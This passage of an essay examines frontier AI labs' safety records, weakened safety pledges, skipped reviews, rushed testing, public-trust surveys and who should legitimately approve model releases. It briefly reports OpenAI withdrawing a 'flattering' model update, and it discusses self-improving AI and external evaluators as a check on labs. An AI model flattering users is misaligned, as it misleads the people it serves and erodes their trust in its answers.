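| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition, and its practices may have changed little since then.

Unlike the White House study, this index counts news reports of harm. xAI failed on current harms partly because its chatbot, Grok, had reportedly produced sexual images of minors. The reviewers also considered the Raine family's lawsuit when they graded OpenAI. They complained that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, where outsiders cannot see what a model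 is doing.

However, companies score higher on some indicators for agreeing with the institute or helping it. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A lab could be very careful and still think such a ban is a mistake. But going by the letter grades, the top four companies would rank in the same order without the information-sharing category.

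Like the others, the index is weak at assessing companies that disclose little. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and must assume official reports are truthful, and that it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. Google DeepMind made a related objection to the July 2025 edition, telling the Guardian its approach to safety went well beyond what the index captured. That is probably true of every large lab, but outsiders can't use unpublished work to judge whether it is.

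xAI's response to the next edition was less informative. When Reuters asked for comment in December 2025, it received what seemed to be an automatic reply: "Legacy media lies".

### Rewriting a promise

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

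Whether a company breaks a promise by rewriting it depends partly on what people thought it had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee about the company's February 2026 policy change, argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the employee concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitments were binding.

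This is a good defence against the charge of breaking the rules, but it is weaker against the charge of misleading people. A commitment that a company can cancel whenever it becomes burdensome is a statement of what the company currently intends. Such statements are still worth publishing, but a legislator deciding whether a law is necessary should give them less weight than a promise the company can't take back.

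Outsiders have trouble telling a sensible correction from a retreat when a company revises its framework without listing or explaining the changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to give reasons for their revisions, but Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

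### The test in India

The clearest reported breach was of a rule in force at the time. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In June 2024, the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval.

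Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an OpenAI director heard about the breach from an employee, just after a long meeting of OpenAI's board at which the executives hadn't mentioned it.

Microsoft, not OpenAI, ran the test, and the board might well have approved it if asked. But a review doesn't protect anyone if a partner can skip it. None of the scoring methods would have revealed the problem from published documents, and a description of the board would have counted in the companies' favour.

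Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, produced evidence on the related question of whether OpenAI's directors could rely on what they were told. In an October 2025 deposition, the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo in 2023 accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever also admitted that he had relied heavily on second-hand information. OpenAI answers such accusations by citing a March 2024 review by an outside law firm, which found that the board had not removed Altman over product safety and that his conduct did not require his removal.

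### Less time for testing

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff. A member of the testing team accepted that doing the tests in a week was not the best approach. The families suing OpenAI say it rushed this model to market.

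The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models. It had given testers six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had sped up the work and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI's reply is partly reasonable, because a computer can run tests in an hour that once took a team a week. But automated tests check for problems that somebody has already thought of. Running them faster won't reveal a danger that emerges only after people have spent two months exploring the model.

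A short test breaks a commitment only if the company promised a longer one. The Financial Times did identify a specific commitment by OpenAI to build specially trained versions of its models to find out how dangerous a determined person could make them. It reported that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent, using an older and less capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for making the commitment but said the public deserved to know if it was not following through.

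### Late and missing system cards

Several companies released models in 2025 without the documents that usually accompany them. The cases differ in how good the excuse was.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and so didn't need one. The White House commitments partly support this argument, since by September 2023 they covered only models more powerful than the company's existing best. But the company itself decides whether a model meets that threshold.

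Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. The company said the early release was experimental, but the public could already use the model, and calling it experimental didn't make any harmful answers less harmful. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind said that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

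xAI released Grok 4 in July with no system card at all and published one in August. Safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI criticised the omission publicly, which is unusual between rivals. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. If so, xAI was a real case of a company that acted without publishing, and for six weeks outsiders couldn't have distinguished it from one that had tested nothing.

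### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks runs, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

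The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Hendrycks said the coalition's members disagree on almost everything else. Six days later, there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

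The range of signatories makes it unlikely that the statement expresses one faction's grievance, but they probably have several different complaints. The head of the Authors Guild and a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, have reasons to object to Anthropic that have little to do with self-improving AI. Igor Babuschkin, another signatory, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Anyone could sign through the website, so the total is weak evidence of what experts think.

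Anthropic's own documents support much of the first accusation. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites the company's share-sale filing, which discloses that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. Anthropic also told investors in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

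The accusation of quietly weakening pledges is half right. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but it announced the new policy and explained its reasons at length. The timing is more awkward for the company. It dropped its promise to pause shortly before the promise might have mattered, about nine months before telling investors that it might be close to one of the dangers the policy covers.

On lobbying, the institute says Anthropic refused to back a California safety bill in 2024 until legislators removed important provisions. Anthropic then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which became law. A company that wanted no regulation would not have endorsed SB 53, although Anthropic might still prefer rules that suit it.

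The institute's leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed a statement condemning Anthropic, which their own index had ranked first in July. David Krueger, one of the index's seven graders, signed too. Ranking first among nine companies doesn't mean Anthropic is safe, and the index gave it only a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety. The statement singles out Anthropic because of its reputation, not because the signatories think xAI or Mistral is more careful.

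Anthropic came closest to answering ten days later, when it replied to its safety critics in general but did not address the pause. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that a careful developer can succeed commercially and rivals then compete to be safer. In September, after a researcher resigned over safety, it had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*), also without addressing the pause.

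The disagreement is largely about how Anthropic affects its competitors. If others would build self-improving AI anyway, a relatively careful leader could set standards that the rest adopt. Eleven companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own. Critics think Anthropic's speed pushes everyone else to go faster. Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

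If rivals copy Anthropic's rules when it makes them stricter, as the company argues, they may also copy it when it relaxes them. One of the index's reviewers thought this was already happening, and wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

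## Would people trust labs more if they knew more about them?

Perhaps people distrust labs because they don't know what labs do. Labs test their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders examine them and sometimes decide not to release them. But very few people will read a 200-page system card, and someone who has never heard of a risk review might reasonably assume that nobody does one. If that is the problem, labs could gain a lot of trust by explaining their work better.

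The claim that people know little is very plausible, since even a major law can go unnoticed. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports on a survey of 1,001 people for the TÜV Association, a German inspection and certification body. If most Germans haven't heard of the law, hardly any can know what it requires of a lab before a release.

Some organisations also link public worry to poor communication. Just Capital, which ranks American companies on how responsibly they behave, reviewed 1,002 large companies and found that 498 disclosed nothing on any of nine AI topics. Its *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* says in the headline that the state of disclosure "isn't helping". That may be true, but most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, and low disclosure could coexist with public worry without causing it.

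### The deficit model

Scholars of science and society call this kind of argument the deficit model, because it blames distrust on a lack of knowledge that experts can supply. One of its best-known critics, the sociologist Brian Wynne, studied sheep farmers in Cumbria after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Officials restricted sales of sheep that had grazed on contaminated hills and said the restrictions would last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted for years. The scientists had assumed that radioactive caesium would behave as it does in clay soil, but much of the hill land was peat. The farmers distrusted the scientists partly because they knew the land better, and partly because many remembered official secrecy about a 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site. Explaining radiation to them would not have addressed either reason.

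People also judge the same facts by different values. Reviewing earlier research in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) note that trust in science depends on scientists' integrity and goodwill as well as their expertise. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found that Americans' concern about AI was related to whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation, as well as to their experience with chatbots and their trust in science. Someone who wants companies to prove a technology safe before selling it might become more worried after reading Anthropic's statement that the risk from known weapons is low "but still not negligible".

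Information may still help in some cases. The deficit model could hold for chatbots even if it fails for nuclear power, so it needs testing on AI.

### Experts are keener on AI but not on AI companies

If ignorance causes distrust, experts should trust AI companies much more than the public does. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) uses data from the second half of 2024 to compare 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them.

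| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| AI designers take men's views into account at least somewhat well | 42% | 75% |
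| They do so for women's views | 27% | 44% |
| They do so for White adults' views | 40% | 73% |
| They do so for Black adults' views | 19% | 27% |

Experts are 39 points more likely than the public to be hopeful about AI's effect on the country, but only 4 points less likely to lack confidence in AI companies. What experts have learned about AI seems to make them like it more without much improving their opinion of the firms that sell it. However, people could also answer "not sure", which the public tends to do more often than experts, so the share who say they trust companies could differ by more than 4 points.

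Among the experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. The two groups differed by only 8 points in their confidence in the government, so general trustfulness doesn't explain much of the gap. Industry experts may be more confident because they have seen the labs' precautions for themselves, but people who distrust AI companies may also avoid working for them, and those who do work for them have reasons to think well of their employers. Even so, one industry expert told the researchers that responsibility doesn't play a large role in what companies pursue or how quickly they release it.

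Experts were more likely than the public to say that designers take each group's views into account, but this supports the deficit model less than it first appears to, because about four in ten members of the public said they weren't sure. Among the rest, roughly 70% thought designers took men's views into account and 45% thought they took women's into account, close to the experts' 75% and 44%. Experts were therefore more likely to have an opinion, but their opinions were similar to those of the public. Experts also disagreed by gender, which knowledge can't easily explain. Half of the male experts thought designers took women's views into account, compared with only 27% of the female experts.

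These results are evidence against the idea that understanding AI makes people trust the companies. But most AI experts don't work at labs, so the results don't show how knowing more about the companies would affect trust.

### People who say they know a lot are more worried

In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 telephone poll, people who felt they knew the most about AI were the most likely to be very concerned.

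| Answer | Know a great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 79% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| AI's leaders don't represent their interests | 64% | 55% | 43% | 29% |
| AI's leaders do represent their interests | 9% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 25% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

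Only about 200 people said they knew a great deal, so their 50% has a margin of error of around 9 points. Even so, the 19-point gap between them and the people who knew hardly anything is unlikely to be due to chance.

But people can worry about AI and still trust the labs that develop it. The question about whether AI's leaders represent them is closer to a question about trust, and there too the people who claimed the most knowledge were the most likely to answer no. They were also the most likely to answer yes, because far fewer of them said they didn't know enough to judge. Among people who gave a definite answer, 88% of those who claimed the most knowledge said no, compared with 97% of those who claimed the least. Learning about AI may mostly lead people who were unsure to decide that its leaders don't represent them.

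Self-rated knowledge is also a poor measure of knowledge. Confident people overrate themselves, and 22% of the youngest generation claimed to know a great deal, compared with 3% of the oldest. Knowing "about AI" could also mean knowing how to write a good prompt. And concern may lead to knowledge, since people who are already frightened may read more about AI.

A study that quizzed people about AI gave a result more favourable to the deficit model. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) tested what 600 people in Singapore knew about AI and had them rate descriptions of invented companies. Those who were better at identifying AI's characteristics rated the companies slightly higher. This is a reason not to conclude from the American poll that knowledge makes people hostile.

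### More use, same confidence

People can also learn about AI by using it. But Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies stayed at 59% while chatbot use rose from 33% to 49%. Chatbot use may still have had an effect on confidence that was too small to notice in these figures.

If the extra 16% of Americans who took up chatbots had started with the same doubts as everyone else, about 9% of all Americans would be new users who lacked confidence. If using a chatbot had given half of them confidence, the national share lacking it would have fallen from 59% to about 54%, a change that surveys of more than 5,000 people would probably have detected. If it had given only one in ten confidence, the share would have fallen by one point, too little to distinguish from chance. The change in the question about chatbot use and the opposite shifts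 among Republicans and Democrats add to the uncertainty.

Other trends in the United States don't suggest that familiarity makes people more favorable to AI. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do but are more likely to expect it to harm society. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a small shift in AI's favor worldwide, with the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rising from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

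Two surveys are weak evidence of a trend, and *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) criticizes how little polling tracks opinion on AI over time. In any case, people who use a chatbot learn whether it can fix a spreadsheet, but almost nothing about whether the company tested its ability to help with biological weapons.

### What experiments find

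People choose what they read and which products they use, so surveys can't easily separate the effect of information from the reasons people sought it out. Experiments can, because researchers randomly assign what each person reads.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested certification labels. In the largest of their three experiments, 846 people, nearly all of them living in the UK, read about imaginary AI systems that screened applicants or recommended entertainment. Some saw a label and read that experts from a specialist foundation had checked the system. Others read that it had no certification. On a seven-point scale, the label raised trust in the system's competence from 4.27 to 5.06, and trust in its goodwill and integrity from 3.75 to 4.69.

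These are large effects for a logo and a paragraph of text. The comparison group was told that a system had no certification, which may have made it look worse than saying nothing would have. But in an earlier experiment without that statement, the label raised trust by about as much (0.95 and 0.84 points), though that experiment had only 128 participants, whom the researchers recruited through social media and direct messages.

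The label also lowered people's ratings of products without it. People who had seen a certified system rated an uncertified one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no label. If one lab earned such a label, a rival could lose trust without changing anything it does.

In the Singapore experiment, openness mattered more than outside standards. Prissé and colleagues varied five features of the invented companies and had each person rate dozens of combinations. A company with the worst description on all five got a grade of about 2.9. These are the average changes for the best description of each feature, compared with the worst:

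| Feature | Change in grade |
|---|---|
| Fully explains how its AI works | +1.82 |
| Considers the benefits to society and listens to customers | +1.52 |
| Follows international standards instead of its own | +0.62 |
| Its AI copes with many complex situations | +0.14 |
| Designs its own training data | +0.02 |

This result is weaker support for labs explaining themselves than it first appears, because the participants never saw an explanation. They read only that the company provided one, so they ended the experiment knowing no more about AI than when they started. Their trust rose in response to a sign of the company's attitude, not the facts that the deficit model says people need.

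The company's own explanations also raised trust about three times as much as international standards did. That seems to conflict with *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues that developers "cannot earn trust through self-attestation" and that independent bodies should certify them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise cites polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation to companies' self-assessments. The difference may be that the company was invented, so participants knew of nothing in its past that would make them doubt its explanations. People reading a real lab's explanations may remember a lawsuit or an abandoned promise.

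Information about what AI can do is less reassuring. In the experiment by Nikolova and Angrisani, 1,491 American adults read short news items about advances in either AI or other science. Those who read about AI trusted the advances less. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating, where the AI item was about chatbot companions. The experiment can't show whether the items lowered anyone's trust, because every participant read one. It does suggest that labs can't expect news about an impressive new model to have the same effect as news about other scientific advances.

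None of these experiments tested the effect of telling people about a real lab's safety tests or its decision to hold back a model. They make it likely that a short message can raise trust in an unfamiliar product for a few minutes. It is harder to know whether a system card could raise trust in a company that people already distrust. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this by giving half of the participants an accurate summary of a system card.

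### Would a pause raise trust?

Actions might persuade people more than documents. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,000 American adults, conducted on a single day in August without random sampling. When asked about a pause in AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model, 55% said it would increase their trust in AI models, though only 17% said by a lot. Slightly fewer, 51%, said it would increase their trust in AI companies.

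People were predicting how a pause would affect their own trust, and the question gave them a reason to approve by describing the pause as a way to evaluate models more carefully. Since 72% supported a pause, many may have said it would raise their trust just to express that support. A real pause would come with news about why it had happened, and some people would conclude that the companies had found something frightening.

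Researchers could measure the effect by telling a random half of a sample that a lab had delayed a model, then asking everyone how much they trust that lab. If 30% of both halves trusted it, the news would have had no effect, even if most people had said beforehand that it would. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April gave pollsters a real case to use.

Of those who told Just Capital that a pause would make no difference to their trust, 43% said they would still distrust AI, and 23% said they trusted AI anyway. Better communication seems unlikely to change either group's trust much.

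### Trusting checks that don't exist

Ignorance can also make people trust labs too much. Someone might assume that a powerful model needs official approval before release, as a new medicine does, or that independent experts always test it.

There is little evidence on how common this is. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) offers the best hint. It asked people to imagine working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest model had experiences of its own. One group read that the company had safeguards against the model suffering, another read that it had none, and a third read nothing about safeguards. Participants then answered on a scale from support to opposition. Among the public, 60% of those told there were no safeguards chose one of the two answers at one end, compared with 34% of those told nothing and 30% of those told there were safeguards.

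People who were told nothing about safeguards therefore answered much like people who had been promised protection. They may have assumed that a company would take precautions. Or they may not have thought about safeguards at all, while people who were told there were none may have been alarmed. The scenario also concerned harm to an AI rather than to people, and the study measured support rather than trust.

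In Singapore, Prissé and colleagues found that a product's performance barely affected participants' trust. They suggest that people similarly assumed the product would work well enough for ordinary use. The certification experiments suggest a related danger. The labels that raised trust were fictional, as were the AI systems, so a company that awarded itself an impressive badge might get much of the same benefit, at least until somebody exposed it.

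Most Americans think the government is doing too little to regulate AI, so they probably don't believe that strict laws protect them. But people who want tougher rules can still be wrong about the current ones. An honest campaign to inform the public would have to mention that California's SB 53 doesn't require labs to get official permission or an outside evaluation before releasing a model. Anyone who had assumed otherwise would probably trust the labs less, with good reason.

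## What gives a lab's release decisions legitimacy?

No law required Anthropic to get permission before it began selling Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its own staff had judged the safeguards good enough. If they were wrong, the mistake might have harmed even people who had never used a chatbot. Someone who trusted Anthropic's staff could still reasonably ask what gave the company the right to take that risk for everyone.

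A lab's release decisions may be legitimate because people accept them, which surveys can measure, or because people ought to accept them, which has to be argued for.

### Whether people accept the decision-maker

Much research on acceptance starts from *Managing Legitimacy*, a 1995 article by the sociologist Mark Suchman. It defines an organisation's legitimacy as a general perception that its actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of some society. Because this perception is general, an organisation can survive an occasional scandal. It can also break the norms and stay legitimate as long as nobody notices, since legitimacy depends on what people perceive. For example, the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India did not reduce Microsoft's or OpenAI's legitimacy in this sense until the story came out.

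Suchman describes three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from serving people's interests. A bank that received Mythos Preview to fix its software had good reason to accept Anthropic's choice of partners, while a hospital left off the list had much less reason to. Moral legitimacy comes from people judging that the organisation is doing the right thing, whoever benefits. Cognitive legitimacy exists when people take an arrangement for granted, just as few people ask who authorised the latest version of a spreadsheet program.

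Labs inherited this last kind of legitimacy, which comes from being taken for granted, from the software industry, which has usually released products without asking permission. They seem to be losing it, because large majorities of Americans now say the government should be able to stop a release. The labs have probably contributed to this loss by warning that such products may soon help people make weapons, which makes it hard to take a launch for granted.

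Good publicity could improve a lab's standing on all three without changing any of its release decisions, so legitimacy must depend on more than acceptance.

### Results, procedure and consent

Philosophers who ask when people ought to accept an authority mostly appeal to its results, its procedures or the consent of those it affects.

If legitimacy depends on results, a company may decide alone provided that it decides well, or at least better than anyone else would. But a good record can be luck. If each of a lab's releases carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, the lab would still have about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of getting through ten releases without one. Outsiders could therefore learn very little from ten uneventful launches about whether the lab's judgement was sound.

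A lab that approves its own product violates an old procedural principle in law, that nobody should judge their own case. Written thresholds and published reasons help, but the lab can rewrite the thresholds, and the people who bear the risk have no hearing before the decision and no way to appeal it afterwards.

Consent is the hardest test for a company to pass. Customers accept its terms of service, but a person who dies in an epidemic started with a chatbot's help never agreed to the risk. However, requiring everyone's express consent would rule out every decision-maker, since no government has it from everyone it governs. Withholding a model also affects people who didn't agree to it, such as the security teams that lost Fable 5 in June. Most defenders of consent therefore accept a weaker standard, such as a fair vote or rules that reasonable people could accept.

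The philosopher Seth Lazar combines several of these ideas in his work on people who govern through algorithms. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, Lazar holds that power must be used for the right purpose, through the right procedure and by the right people. He worries most about who holds it, because those who design the systems through which people now deal with one another have gained the power to set society's course, which undermines people's ability to set it together.

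*Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (Jørgensen, 2023) takes Lazar's central insight to be that design choices in algorithmic systems are themselves a form of governance, so the limits on just governance apply to them. On this view, a lab does more than make products. The view fits a chatbot's safeguards quite well, since a classifier that blocks questions about viruses acts as a rule for millions of people. A release decision is one step removed but, if anything, more important, because it determines which rules and risks people will face.

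According to the summary in MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Lazar also argues that governing power must be public enough for people to know about it and challenge it. When Fable 5 switched to a weaker model unannounced, for example, researchers could not object to a rule they didn't know existed.

On Lazar's account, then, a company that decides alone could still be the wrong one to decide, even if it has a good purpose and a decent procedure.

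### Leaving it to the labs

Labs know the most about their models. Anthropic's staff had worked with Mythos 5.1 throughout its training, while METR, the outside evaluator, had ten business days. Labs can also act quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update three days after finishing the rollout. Governments are slower. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, first called for a slowdown in September. Labs have also sometimes been stricter than anyone required, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview.

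Expertise gives people a strong claim to be heard but a much weaker claim to decide. A surgeon understands an operation far better than the patient does, but still needs the patient's consent. People inside the labs also disagree about releases. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

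The labs' leaders don't strongly defend the present arrangement either. On 30 November, Amodei asked for binding laws. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and for labs to prove their safeguards before each new step.

Amodei (2026) would still leave the company to decide whether to stop developing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects stopping, partly because he thinks AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends on the judgement of people who would lose a great deal by stopping.

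### Letting governments decide

A government can bind every lab at once, so no lab can say that holding back is pointless because a rival will go ahead. It can also consider harms that don't affect the lab, such as lost jobs in another industry, and voters can replace it if it decides badly.

In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wrote that governments should stop or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

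The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a poor demonstration of the idea. An elected administration issued it, but without explaining the security concern. Chatham House describes the wider approach as volatile and points out that blocking models just before release doesn't slow the development of new ones.

The American government is also an interested party. Chatham House reports that on 5 June, a week before the directive, the administration told its agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Officials who judge whether a model is safe may therefore work for a customer that wants the company to loosen its rules. And American voters can't consent for Europeans, who face many of the same risks but have no say in the decision.

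These are good objections to officials improvising, but weaker ones to a law that sets a standard in advance, requires reasons and allows appeals. Many countries regulate medicines roughly this way, with the manufacturer running the trials and a regulator deciding whether the drug may go on sale. This delays new drugs, and some patients suffer while they wait.

### Evaluators as a check

If people trust neither companies nor governments, independent evaluators could at least check the facts. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside labs with roughly the same access as employees, as financial supervisors do in some banks. Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily, and METR has begun the work.

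Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the salary, will eventually apply to join the company.

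METR's record so far is better than this predicts. In November it published an awkward estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic still released its next model a few days later. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic’s discretion". An evaluator in that position can embarrass a lab but can't stop it from releasing a model.

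Bodies that companies create for themselves have similar limits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors but can't stop a launch. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but the committee's members sit on OpenAI's own board. Meta went further in content moderation. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, can overrule the company on whether an individual post stays up. This shows that a company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions, but one post matters far less to Meta than a new model does to a lab.

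Even a perfectly independent evaluator could not settle whether a model's risks are acceptable. It might establish that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe epidemic, but whether better medical research justifies that risk is a value judgment, and the public did not elect evaluators such as METR to make it.

### A role for the public

Ordinary people could help decide whether a safeguard's benefits justify the inconvenience it causes. Fable 5's safeguards, for instance, block some harmless biology questions in order to make weapons harder to build. Experts can estimate how many students the safeguards will annoy and how much harder they make it to build a weapon, but they have no special authority on whether the added protection justifies annoying that many students.

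Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried asking the public for input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own rules, but the public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. A model Anthropic trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests than a comparison model and was about as capable. The exercise had little lasting effect on the company's products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

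OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers and compared their views with the guidelines in its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the guidelines. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged.

Both exercises led to some changes, so they weren't purely symbolic. But the companies asked participants how a chatbot should behave, not how much danger is acceptable or whether to release a particular model. The companies also chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. A lab that wanted to share power could let a randomly selected panel hear the evidence and set one of its risk limits, and promise in advance to keep to that limit even if the lab disliked it.

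### What people say they want

In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about all this. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports these results:

| Proposal or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies must disclose safety tests of their most powerful systems | 89% support |
| Independent reviewers must examine those systems before release | 89% support |
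| The federal government may block a system found to pose a risk | 80% support |
| Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) would give the government the final say. More people also thought that rules companies propose for themselves mainly serve the companies (43%) than thought they mainly protect the public (9%).

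I would not rely heavily on the 89% support for disclosure, and a legislator shouldn't either. The four recorded answers, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as unsure. The question about the final say let people answer that they were unsure, and over a third did. Still, if a quarter of the supporters of disclosure had no real opinion, 67% of respondents would still have supported it. The question about blocking is vaguer because it doesn't specify who "found" the risk or how large it was, and every powerful model poses some risk.

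The poll's timing also matters, because Verasight ran it on 18 and 19 June, while Anthropic's two models were switched off on the government's orders. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the model's safety, 30% of respondents chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the dispute.

The same survey shows how easily people endorse a drastic policy. Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies give half of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and 69% supported it, or 64% when the question named its sponsor, Senator Bernie Sanders. Few respondents can have thought through the consequences, and they may not have thought through those of pre-release review either.

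In Pew's February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, more than the 59% who felt that way about companies. If both polls are roughly right, at most 33% of people have confidence in the government, while 49% want it to have the final say, so at least 16% want the government to decide despite doubting that it will do it well.

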